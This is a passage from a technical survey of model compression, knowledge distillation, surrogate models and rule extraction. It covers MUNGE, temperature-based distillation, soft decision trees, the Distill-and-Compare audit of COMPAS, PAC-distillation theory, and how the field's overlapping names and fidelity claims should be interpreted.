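A surrogate model doesn't have to be readable. Zeng and Martinez (2000), in *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, cited Craven and Shavlik's extraction work but wanted to save storage. They sampled artificial inputs based on the distribution of the training data, used the ensemble to label them, and trained one neural network on the labeled inputs.

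Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) gave this practice its first widely used name, *model compression*. The best models at the time were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large for a hearing aid or a pocket computer and too slow for a search engine. Buciluǎ and colleagues compressed these ensembles into small neural networks, some with about a thousandth as many parameters.

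A small network needs many labelled inputs to copy an ensemble well. The generator MUNGE makes them from pairs of similar training cases:

1. Copy the training data.
2. For each case in the copy, find its nearest neighbour.
3. Go through the features one at a time and, with probability p, exchange the two cases' values. For a numerical feature, draw each new value from a bell curve centred on the other case's value. The standard deviation is the gap between the two values divided by a number s.
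4. Save the altered copy and start again from the original data, until there are enough inputs.

For example, suppose an applicant is 30, the nearest neighbour is 34, and s = 2. If the program changes the applicant's age, it draws the new age from a bell curve centred on 34 with a standard deviation of 2, so the new age almost always lies between 28 and 40. If the neighbour were 60, the standard deviation would be 15. The web page *Model Compression and MUNGE* provides code for the method, in which the user sets the probability of a change, the spread and the number of copies.

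### Distillation and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the term "distillation" for a version of this method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and credited Caruana's group with the strategy. They call the original the "cumbersome" model. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) uses "distillation" more broadly, for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one. For a deep network, "cumbersome" might just mean "too large". Many later researchers call the original the teacher and the copy the student.

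A neural network that classifies inputs first calculates a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. For three classes with scores of 4, 2 and 0:

| Score | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 20 |
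|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.332 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.301 |

A hard label would record only that the first class was the most probable, while the soft label also shows how much more plausible the second class was than the third. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network shown a photo of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratios between such probabilities show how the network generalises.

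At temperature 1, the student can hardly learn from these ratios if the teacher is very confident. Suppose that for an image of a handwritten 2, the teacher gives the digit 3 a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the digit 7 a probability of $10^{-9}$. The image looks much more like a 3 than a 7, but both numbers are so small that they barely affect the student's training. A temperature of T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 20, the 3 is about 50% as probable as the 2 and the 7 about 35% as probable, so the student now has to reproduce the difference between the 3 and the 7.

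The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has two parts. Let $p^{(T)}$ be the teacher's probabilities at temperature T, $q^{(T)}$ the student's, and $y$ the true label, written as a probability of 1 for the correct class. Cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, is lowest when q equals p. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

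The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards correct answers. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the second part. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the drop in the first part's influence on the student's weights, which shrinks by roughly that factor as the temperature rises. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

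Caruana's group had solved the problem of tiny probabilities by training the small network to match the logits, minimising the squared differences. Hinton and colleagues show that distillation does nearly the same thing at very high temperatures, provided the logits for each input average zero. At lower temperatures, very negative logits have less influence on the student's training. This can help, because the teacher's training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise. When the student had only 30 units in each of its two hidden layers, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results.

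### What soft labels added

The first tests used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. Its training used images shifted by up to two pixels and dropout, which switches off random units to prevent overfitting. It made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The small network was never trained on shifted images, so it must have learned some of what the large network had learned from those images through the soft labels.

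In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because its bias for the class 3 was far too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned about threes from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for other digits. Hinton and colleagues chose this increase because it worked best on the test set, so a user without labelled threes could not have found it in the same way.

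The method also worked for speech recognition, where a network assigns each short slice of a recording to one of 14,000 sound classes. A single network classified 58.9% of the slices correctly, and an ensemble of ten classified 61.1% correctly. A distilled network the same size as the single one reached 60.8%, retaining 86% of the ensemble's improvement.

Soft labels helped most when there was little training data. When trained on 3% of the recordings with hard labels, the network reached 44.5% accuracy, which fell sharply if training continued. With soft labels for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%. The soft labels came from a network trained on all the recordings, so the other 97% still contributed indirectly.

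### Distilling language models

In current work on language models, the student is usually another language model, as opaque as its teacher, and it can learn from text the teacher generates. Companies that sell access to a model may want to know whether a competitor has copied it this way. *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes an audit for such cases. The teacher's owner supplies questions with answers, and the auditor runs the teacher on them to get its written reasoning, then tests whether the suspect model shows signs of having learned from the teacher. The test uses either the suspect's probabilities for each next word or only the text it generates.

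### A decision tree with soft labels

An ordinary decision tree can also learn from soft labels if it predicts the probabilities as numbers, as a regression tree does. Each leaf then holds the average probabilities of its training examples.

Suppose four loan applicants fall in the same leaf, and the oracle would grant all of them a loan. Its probabilities for "grant" are 0.97 and 0.95 for the two who have been in their job for years, and 0.57 and 0.55 for the two who have just started. With hard labels, all four examples have the label "grant", so the learner stops splitting. With soft labels, it can split on time in the job and create leaves with averages of 0.96 and 0.56, which show that the oracle only narrowly accepts the two new employees.

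But the extra test changes no decision. In a tree limited to a few tests, it may displace one that would have corrected a disagreement with the oracle about the class, so soft labels can lower fidelity as measured by classes. A high temperature also distorts the probabilities in such a tree. If the teacher's scores are 4, 2 and 0, a leaf trained at temperature 4 would give 51% for a class to which the teacher gives 87% at the normal temperature of 1.

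### Soft decision trees

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, uses "model distillation" to mean a class of explanation methods in which a transparent model learns to mimic a network. For one such method, described in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) designed a tree that can learn from soft labels by the same kind of gradual adjustment as a network.

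In their tree, each test uses all the features and sends a case both ways, with different probabilities. The probability of going right at node i is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ contains one weight for each feature, $b_i$ is a bias and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that neural networks use. A larger $\beta$ makes the decision more clear-cut. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf that the case is most likely to reach.

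The user chooses the depth first, and training then adjusts all the weights and leaves together. For a case with target probabilities $t_k$, the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and each leaf, weighted by the chance $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching that leaf:

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_k t_k \log Q_k^\ell$$

$Q_k^\ell$ is the probability of class k at leaf $\ell$. This formula follows Frosst and Hinton's verbal description. Their printed version also takes the logarithm of the double sum, which can't be right because the sum is negative.

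Some nodes sent almost every case the same way and stopped learning, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. The penalty halves with each level down the tree, because an uneven split may be appropriate near the bottom.

They compared trees trained on the true labels with trees trained on a network's soft labels. On MNIST, the targets mixed the network's predictions with the true labels. The Connect4 task is to predict the outcome of a board game from a position, and the Letter task is to recognise capital letters from numerical measurements.

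| Data set | Depth | Tree, true labels | Tree, soft labels | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

Soft labels helped on all three datasets. They closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. Even on MNIST, the distilled tree made about four times as many errors as the network (3.24% versus 0.79%).

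Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but we can bound it from the error rates. On MNIST, the tree and the network must have agreed on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. On Letter, the tree's agreement with the ensemble was between 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree is a rather poor description of the ensemble's behavior. Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, and for that purpose accuracy matters more than fidelity.

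#### Is a soft tree readable?

Frosst and Hinton argue that a person can understand a classification by looking at the tests along one path. With images, the weights of each test form a picture. In one MNIST tree, a node near the bottom only has to separate 3 from 8, and its picture highlights the two places where the ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. In the Connect4 tree, the first test separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, a distinction that a person can use.

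However, the MNIST tree in their illustration has a depth of 4, while the accuracy figures are for a tree of depth 8. The deeper tree has 255 tests with 784 weights each, one for every pixel. The explanation of a single answer consists of eight pictures with 6,272 weights in total, so a person can't work out the tree's answer for a new image by hand. For data such as Letter, the weights don't form a picture, and each test is a long weighted sum, as in the oblique trees that Engelhardt and colleagues extracted from controllers.

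Because the tree's decisions are soft, a case reaches each leaf only with some probability. If the more likely branch has a 90% probability at each of eight nodes, the chance of reaching the leaf at the end of that path is only 43%, yet the tree answers from this leaf alone. Averaging over all the leaves made the tree slightly more accurate, but Frosst and Hinton decided against it because the explanation would then have to include every test in the tree. They did not test whether people understand these trees.

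### Distill-and-Compare

An auditor often can't query a company's model and has only records of its past scores. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this situation. The method needs a dataset with each person's risk score and actual outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan.

1. Train a transparent model to predict the scores. This is the mimic model.
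2. Train a second model of the same kind, on the same people and features, to predict the real outcomes. This is the outcome model.
3. Compare the effects of each feature in the two models.

The mimic model and the outcome model are both additive models with optional terms for pairs of features, so each feature has a curve that shows how it raises or lowers the risk. Subtracting the outcome model's curve from the mimic model's shows where the scores are higher or lower than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues did not use trees because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another. They also calculated confidence intervals for the differences to avoid mistaking noise for a disagreement.

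The two models have to predict on the same scale. A Chicago police risk score, for instance, was nearly unrelated to real risk below 350 but rose steeply with it above that. In such cases, Tan and colleagues first transformed the scores so that equal steps in the score corresponded to equal steps in risk.

#### Two tests with known answers

In one test, Tan and colleagues used a published formula that estimates how likely a person stopped by the New York police is to have a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They applied it to 126,457 stops described by 40 features. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave all other features a weight of 0.

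The Chicago data had 16 features, of which the police said they used eight. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex. Those eight were informative in the outcome model, so the police could have used them to improve their predictions.

#### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It runs from 1 to 10, and the company does not publish how it works. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people from a county in Florida. The mimic model and the outcome model largely agreed on the effect of previous offences. They disagreed elsewhere:

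- For defendants aged 18 and 19, the mimic model predicted low risk, while the outcome model put the risk of the young highest.
- The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk and white people a lower risk than the outcomes justified. The outcomes may themselves reflect past discrimination.
- The mimic model overestimated the risk for women and underestimated it for men.

Tan and colleagues don't claim to know the reasons. Few people in the data were very young, and only 19% were women. The researchers also found that the effect of being very young depends strongly on other features, such as charge severity. If COMPAS ignores such interactions, it may have to treat all very young defendants alike.

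The mimic model copied COMPAS poorly, with a typical error of 2.0 points on the ten-point scale. A random forest did no better, and a linear model was only slightly worse at 2.1. Adding 3,000 people to the data reduced the error only to 1.98. Tan and colleagues therefore suspected that COMPAS uses information missing from the data.

They designed a test for missing features. For example, a score might depend on whether a person has a job, which the auditor's data don't include. If people without a job also reoffend more often, both of the auditor's models will tend to make larger errors for the same people. A positive correlation between the two models' errors is therefore a sign that a feature may be missing. For COMPAS, the confidence interval for this correlation ran from 0.10 to 0.13, whereas for the other three scores the correlation was zero or very close to it. The test can't detect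 a missing feature that affects the score but has no relation to the outcome.

This weakens the finding about race. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race even if a score doesn't use it directly, because the score may still depend on related features. But if one of those features is missing from the data, the mimic model may assign its effect to race. The audit shows that scores differ by race among people who are alike in the recorded features, but not how COMPAS produces the difference.

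### PAC-distillation

All of these methods were tested in experiments but had few guarantees. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) asks how much data and computing time it takes to copy a model. He starts from PAC-learning ("probably approximately correct" learning), a standard framework in learning theory.

Let f be a model from a source class, such as neural networks, and g a model from a target class, such as decision trees. The error of the copy is the probability that the two give different answers to an input drawn from a distribution D:

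$$\text{error}_{f,D}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[g(x) \neq f(x)]$$

This is 1 minus fidelity. An algorithm A distils the source class into the target class if, for every f in the source class and every distribution D,

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}_{f,D}(A(S,f)) \leq \epsilon\big] \geq 1 - \delta$$

where S is a random sample of n inputs and the algorithm stays within a fixed time limit. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, the copy must have a fidelity of at least 95% in at least 99% of attempts.

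In PAC-learning, the algorithm receives the inputs in S and their correct labels. In PAC-distillation, it receives the inputs and the model f, including the weights if f is a network. Distillation is never harder than learning, because the algorithm can use f to label the inputs and then learn from those labels. Pedagogical extraction falls between the two, since it can query f on any input but can't inspect its internals.

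If the target class always contains an arbitrarily close copy of f, distillation needs only on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ inputs, however complicated the models are. For the values above, that is about 92 inputs, up to a constant factor. The algorithm already has f, so it uses the sample only to determine which inputs occur in practice. This result holds for classes whose models can be numbered one by one, and it doesn't bound computing time. It also doesn't cover the usual case, in which even the best small tree is an imperfect copy. Finding a tree nearly as good as the best one can then take far more inputs, and for some classes no finite number is enough.

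#### Models that use only a few features

Queries can save time, for example when a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but its answer depends on only five of them. Learning which five from noisy examples is thought to take on the order of $100^5$, or ten billion, steps.

This is easy with queries to the network and requires no access to its weights. The search starts with two inputs that get different answers and changes half of the features in which they differ from the first input's values to the second's. If the answer changes, the search continues in that half; otherwise, it continues in the other. About seven queries isolate one relevant feature. Repeating the search finds the others, and $2^5 = 32$ further queries give the answer for every combination of the five.

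#### Recovering a tree from a network's weights

Finding the smallest decision tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, and in general remains so even with queries. Boix-Adserà avoids this difficulty by using the network's activations.

His method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network's activations encode meaningful properties of the input in a simple way. Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden activations for input x. The network represents a property g linearly if there are weights $w_g$, with a length of at most τ, such that

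$$w_g \cdot \varphi(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

For a tree, each property is the set of conditions along a path that starts at the top. In the loan tree from the beginning, these properties include "no missed payment" and "no missed payment and income above 30,000". For each property, some weighted sum of the activations must equal 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm has two phases. The first searches for the conditions:

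1. Start with the empty condition, which is always true.
2. Extend each condition on the current list by one feature in every possible way.
3. For each extended condition, fit a weighted sum of the activations to it. This is called a linear probe.
4. Keep the conditions that the probe can reproduce, and go back to step 2 until the maximum depth.

The search stays manageable because a network can't represent very many such conditions with short weight vectors, as Boix-Adserà proves.

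In the second phase, the algorithm builds the best tree from the conditions it has found. Each condition's value is the share of all inputs that meet it and get a "yes" from the network, minus the share that meet it and get a "no". Take the ten loan applicants from the first chapter of this subject, with "grant" as "yes". "Missed a payment" has the value −0.5, "no missed payment and income above 30,000" has 0.4, and "no missed payment and lower income" has −0.1. The tree's score is the sum of the values of its leaves labelled "yes", minus the sum for those labelled "no". The three-leaf tree therefore scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1. The score always equals twice the fidelity minus 1, so this tree has 100% fidelity. A tree that tests only income scores 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so its fidelity is 70%.

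Boix-Adserà proves that this takes polynomial time, so the time does not explode as the number of features or the size of the tree grows, but only under strong assumptions:

- The network already computes a small decision tree.
- It represents all the conditions along the tree's paths linearly, with weights that are not too large.
- All features are yes-or-no, and every combination of them is equally likely.

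If the combinations are not assumed to be equally likely, the time also grows with $2^r$ for a tree of depth $r$. This factor is a manageable 32 at depth 5 but about a million at depth 20.

He tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees with 100 features. There were five trees for each depth, and the practical version kept a fixed number of the best conditions at every step:

| Depth | Conditions kept | Inputs on which the extracted tree is correct | Probes | Share of all possible conditions |
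|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all five trees | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all five trees | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four trees, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

The experiment supports the linear representation hypothesis for these networks, since the search would fail without it. But Boix-Adserà trained every network on data from a small tree. A network trained on molecules or loan records probably computes something that no small tree can match, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. He suggests that the same two phases could work with target classes closer to what such networks compute.

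He also proposes using distillation to rank kinds of models by how interpretable they are. One kind is at least as interpretable as another if a fast method can turn every model of the first kind into a model of the second, because anyone can then make the conversion. By this standard, a network that meets his assumptions is at least as interpretable as a decision tree, even though nobody can read the network before converting it.

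## How the names overlap and where authors disagree

Boix-Adserà calls his method distillation, though it reads a network's hidden activations and returns a decision tree. In the 1990s, researchers would probably have called it rule extraction. Researchers working on different problems introduced these names, and each name specifies only some of the six choices that distinguish the methods. The table shows typical practice, and almost every row has exceptions.

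| Name | Access to the model | Query inputs | Labels | Result | Purpose | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decompositional extraction | Weights and units | None, or training inputs | None, or the units' activations | Rules, often M-of-N | Understand the network | Fidelity, accuracy, size |
| Pedagogical extraction | Answers only | Training or artificial inputs | Mostly hard | Tree or rules | Understand or predict | Fidelity, accuracy, size |
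| Oracle coaching, original sense | Answers only | Production data | Hard, or numbers | Tree or rule list | Predict one batch | Accuracy on that batch |
| Oracle coaching, wider sense | Answers only | Training inputs | Hard, or numbers | Any readable model | Understand the model | Match in predictions |
| Global surrogate | Usually answers only | Usually training inputs | Hard, or numbers | Any readable model | Understand the model | Fidelity or R² |
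| Compression | Answers only | Many artificial inputs | Usually soft | Small network | Save memory and time | Accuracy |
| Distillation | Usually answers only | Usually training inputs | Usually soft | Usually another network | Get a cheaper copy | Accuracy |

If the result is a decision tree and the query inputs are the training inputs, pedagogical extraction, oracle coaching in the wider sense and global surrogate modelling are the same procedure. Oracle coaching in the original sense uses different query inputs. Compression and distillation don't require a result that people can read.

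### Which name includes which

Suppose a bank trains a random forest on 1,000 old loan applications, replaces the true answers with the forest's predictions and fits a tree with eight leaves. Researchers have at least five descriptions for this:

- Pedagogical rule extraction. Johansson and colleagues define rule extraction as generating transparent models, typically trees or rule sets, from opaque ones.
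- Surrogate modelling by oracle coaching. Mairhöfer and colleagues use "rule extraction" for something else, namely methods that represent a model's decision logic through explicit rules.
- A form of knowledge distillation. Arzamasov and colleagues treat rule extraction as part of this larger group, in which the final model is generally not interpretable.
- Model extraction, the term that Bastani and colleagues use for their own tree-building method.
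- Symbolic knowledge extraction. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, use this name for any procedure that turns a trained model into knowledge that people and computers can both interpret, as long as the result has high fidelity. They also call the result a surrogate model.

Some of these classifications contradict each other. El Mekkaoui and colleagues treat distillation as a kind of pedagogical rule extraction, distinguished only by its soft labels, whereas Arzamasov and colleagues treat rule extraction as a kind of distillation. They disagree because they use "distillation" differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed only methods that produce rules, so every case of distillation in their review produces something meant to be readable. Arzamasov and colleagues use the term for any training of one model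 on another's outputs. TREPAN learns from hard labels, so it is distillation only in this broader sense.

The claim that rule extraction is a form of distillation, however, works only for pedagogical methods, which train a second model on a network's outputs. SUBSET is a standard example of rule extraction, but it searches the network's weights for rules and never trains a second model on the outputs, so it is hard to see how it could count as distillation.

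*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) defines model distillation as approximating all or part of a deep network with a more interpretable model. Approximating only part of the network is useful for images, because a tree that tests single pixels explains little. A researcher can instead train small models to recognise concepts in the network's hidden activations, then use their outputs as the features of a tree. The tree replaces only the later layers, and building it requires access to the network's internals.

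Surveys of explainable AI also disagree about how these methods relate. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) places rule extraction among the methods that use surrogate models. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) treats rule extraction and distillation as branches of "knowledge extraction" and calls distillation a type of compression. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) lists surrogate models, distillation and rule extraction separately, but adds that research on distillation uses rule-based or tree-based surrogate models. It also calls rule extraction model-agnostic, which is wrong for decompositional methods because they need a network's weights.

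Researchers disagree about which models need explaining. The 2020 paper on behavioural and textual data counts a linear model as a black box if it has many features, while Mairhöfer and colleagues use a linear model as the readable copy of a forest. Both choices are reasonable, since a person can read ten coefficients but not 100,000.

### Disputes about access

Authors disagree about how to classify methods by access, although this division looks more objective because a program either reads the weights or it doesn't. Zhou lists Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as eclectic. Zhou classifies Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method, which learns rules by querying a network, as eclectic, but Arzamasov and colleagues classify it as pedagogical.

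Some methods for recurrent networks did not fit any of the three classes. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in their hidden activations. The methods turn them into finite-state automata, which are diagrams of a limited number of states with rules for moving between them. Zhou reports that Tickle and colleagues added a fourth class, "compositional", for these methods in 1998. The methods are not strictly decompositional, because they don't extract rules from individual units and then combine them. They are not eclectic either, because they have no pedagogical element.

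"Surrogate" and "pedagogical" also differ in meaning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues class the great majority of extraction methods for networks as surrogate, or proxy, methods. They include CRED and DeepRED, which are decompositional because they fit trees to individual units. Boix-Adserà's method would count as eclectic in their scheme, since it examines the hidden units but produces a tree that leads directly from inputs to outputs.

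### Rules for a network and rules using a network

The methods can also be divided by purpose, as in Zhou's distinction between rule extraction *for* neural networks and rule extraction *using* them. He and two colleagues had developed an algorithm for groups of networks. Its rules had high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. The distinction grew out of the practical question of which configuration a user should prefer.

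The standard framework offered no answer, because it asked for four qualities at once: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Zhou proposed dropping one of them, depending on the purpose:

| Purpose | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the network (extraction *for*) | Fidelity, consistency, comprehensibility | Accuracy |
| Get an accurate, readable model (extraction *using*) | Accuracy, consistency, comprehensibility | Fidelity |

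The conflict between fidelity and accuracy comes from the network's errors. In Craven and Shavlik's test on voting records, for example, TREPAN's tree disagreed with the network on 4.1% of inputs. The accuracy figures imply that only the network was right on 2.75% of inputs and only the tree on 1.35%. Correcting the tree on the first group would raise both its fidelity and its accuracy, but making it agree with the network on the second group would raise its fidelity and lower its accuracy.

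Fidelity and accuracy are compatible aims while the network still gets some cases right that the rules get wrong. They must conflict once the rules are more accurate than the network. If a network is right on 90% of inputs and the rules on 94%, the two disagree on at least 4%, so fidelity can't exceed 96%. Zhou notes that many researchers had found extracted rules more accurate than the network, and warns that making such rules more faithful to the network may well make them less accurate. He considers the higher accuracy undesirable for someone who wants to understand the network, because the rules then don't show how the network works.

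Zhou regards an accurate, readable model as the main goal and understanding the network as secondary. He argues that people choose a network because it is more accurate than other techniques on some problems and would use another technique if it did better, so the network is only a tool. This argument fits a researcher who is free to choose a model. It fits less well when a network is already making decisions and somebody has to check it, because a more accurate set of rules would not show what the network does.

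His proposal to drop fidelity also makes more sense for judging finished rules than for building them. The inputs used to query the oracle often have no known answers, so on those inputs a learner can only optimise its agreement with the oracle.

Later definitions did not follow Zhou. El Mekkaoui and colleagues still list all four qualities together, and add completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. Ciatto and colleagues make high fidelity part of their definition, which may exclude some methods Zhou considered most useful. For example, G-REX's rule for Hyundai predicted far better than the networks, but its fidelity was at most 80%. The rule succeeds by Zhou's main criterion, but it is unclear whether it counts as symbolic knowledge extraction because Ciatto and colleagues' definition sets no threshold for high fidelity.

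### Trees and rules from the same forest

The comparison by Mairhöfer and colleagues contains four methods that show how much depends on the chosen criterion:

| Method | Uses the forest's own trees | Answers come from | Result | Family in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | No | The forest's predictions | Tree | Surrogate model |
| SIRUS | No | The forest's predictions | Weighted rules | Rule extraction |
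| ART | Yes | True outcomes | Tree | Surrogate model |
| inTrees | Yes | True outcomes | Rule list | Rule extraction |

If the methods were grouped by access and labels, the plain tree would belong with SIRUS, and ART with inTrees. The families in the last column are instead based on the form of the result, which is a weak basis for a division because every path through a tree is a rule. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, writing that SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit follow the same principle as oracle coaching.

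SIRUS takes its rules from a new forest, so it doesn't use the internal structure of the one it is supposed to explain. Its rules are also less explicit than the family name suggests. Each rule gives one number if its conditions hold and another if they don't, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. One rule is easy to read, but predicting a single case requires adding up the weighted numbers from all of them.

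ART is an awkward example of a surrogate model. Mairhöfer and colleagues define a surrogate as an interpretable model that approximates a complex one, usually by matching its predictions. ART approximates the forest's structure instead, and no step in building it is designed to produce high fidelity.

The same is true of inTrees. It takes its rules from inside the opaque model but, unlike many methods that do this, doesn't guarantee perfect fidelity. In Zhou's terms, it extracts rules *using* a forest. It still matched the forests' predictions best in the benchmark classification tasks, so a method can achieve high fidelity without aiming for it.

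The name can also depend on how a method is used. Researchers developed CART, GUIDE, MOB, CTree, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit to predict observed outcomes. Mairhöfer and colleagues instead fitted them to a forest's predictions in order to explain the forest. SLIM, MRT, ART and inTrees were designed from the start to explain other models.

### A distilled tree that is hard to read

Frosst and Hinton distilled a network into a soft decision tree, whose tests weigh all the features and send each case down both branches with different probabilities. El Mekkaoui and colleagues count this as pedagogical rule extraction, while Bastani and colleagues describe it as model compression. The tree's hierarchy and purpose support the first description, but its tests are hard to read, which supports the second. *A Survey of Techniques All Classifiers Can Learn from Deep Networks* (2019) describes the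 tree as more interpretable than a network, but also compares its inner nodes to a network's hidden units, because each node has its own weights and bias.

A soft tree can become more readable after training. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure for this:

1. Train a soft tree with regularisation, a penalty that encourages a simpler structure.
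2. Freeze it into an ordinary oblique tree, where each case takes only one branch.
3. Prune the tests that are no longer needed.

Freezing a soft tree can change its answers, depending on how the soft tree chose its leaf. Suppose the first test sends a case right with a probability of 55% and left with 45%. The next test splits 60 to 40 on the right and 90 to 10 on the left. The most likely leaf overall is on the left, with a probability of 0.45 × 0.90 = 40.5%, while the most likely leaf on the right has 0.55 × 0.60 = 33%. Frosst and Hinton's tree would answer from the left leaf, but a frozen tree that always takes the more likely branch would go right. Anyone who freezes a distilled tree therefore has to measure its fidelity to the original network again.

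The frozen tree still tests weighted sums. The 2026 paper notes that if the tree's inputs are another network's hidden features, people need a separate explanation of those features.

### Other names

"Mimic model" and "proxy" usually mean the same as "surrogate model". Tan and colleagues call their copy a mimic model even when they use it to audit a score they can't query. In work on distillation, "surrogate" can mean the model that supplies the labels rather than the model trained on them. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (2024) uses the word this way, for what would be the oracle in rule extraction.

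Ciatto and colleagues call the reverse of symbolic knowledge extraction "injection", which means making a model take account of knowledge that people have written down. Towell and Shavlik did both when they built a network from biologists' rules, trained it and extracted corrected rules from it.

In computer security, "model extraction" means recreating someone else's model by querying it, normally with access only to hard labels, according to *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025).

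### Citations between the literatures

The groups have some links. For example, Zeng and Martinez cite Craven and Shavlik, and the PRELIM experiments use MUNGE, a generator from model compression.

Other reference lists also omit clearly relevant work. None of the 34 references in Zhou's 2004 paper is to Breiman and Shang's born-again trees or Domingos's CMM, though Zhou had recently extracted rules from groups of neural networks. The shorter paper by Bastani and colleagues says that previous model extraction approaches focused on specific families of models, and cites three methods for ensembles of trees. But Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, from the mid-1990s, needs only a model's outputs. Neither the shorter paper nor the longer one cites Craven and Shavlik, though the longer one cites model compression, born-again trees and soft decision trees.

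This omission affected the experiments. Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with born-again trees and CART but not with TREPAN, which is the closest predecessor because it also generated inputs for each node. The born-again algorithm instead draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, collecting 1,000 inputs there takes about a million draws. Outperforming the born-again algorithm therefore doesn't show how much the new way of modelling the inputs adds to TREPAN's approach.

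Researchers who used the same name often didn't compare their methods either. Of the 21 earlier pedagogical methods that Arzamasov and colleagues list, only three came with an explicit comparison to another pedagogical method, each time TREPAN. For random forests, one of the two small comparisons before 2026 covered only rule extraction and the other only surrogate trees. As far as Mairhöfer and colleagues know, their study is the first broad comparison to cover both.

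## What agreement between the two models proves

People who extract a tree usually report its fidelity and then read the tree as an account of the opaque model. Mairhöfer and colleagues state the reasoning behind this: if a surrogate is similar enough to the opaque model, a person can interpret it in the model's place, to explain single predictions as well as the variables and structures behind them. Written out, the argument needs five premises:

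1. The tree agrees with the opaque model on nearly all test inputs.
2. It also agrees on the cases somebody wants explained.
3. Models that give the same answers depend on the same features.
4. The tree reflects the model and not the luck of the draw when the program chose its query inputs.
5. The reader understands the tree.

A fidelity figure supports only the first.

### Income and postcode

Suppose a lender's model grants a loan if income is above 30,000 and ignores everything else. In the lender's town, everyone north of the river earns more than that and everyone south of it earns less. Income and postcode therefore separate the grants from the refusals equally well, and a tree extracted with a single test happens to use postcode. The tree's fidelity is 100% on a test set of any size from the town.

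The tree is still wrong about the model. A journalist who read it would accuse the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood, and a refused applicant might think of moving house when a better-paid job would have helped. Conversely, if the model uses postcode, the tree may show income instead and hide the use of postcode from a regulator who is looking for it.

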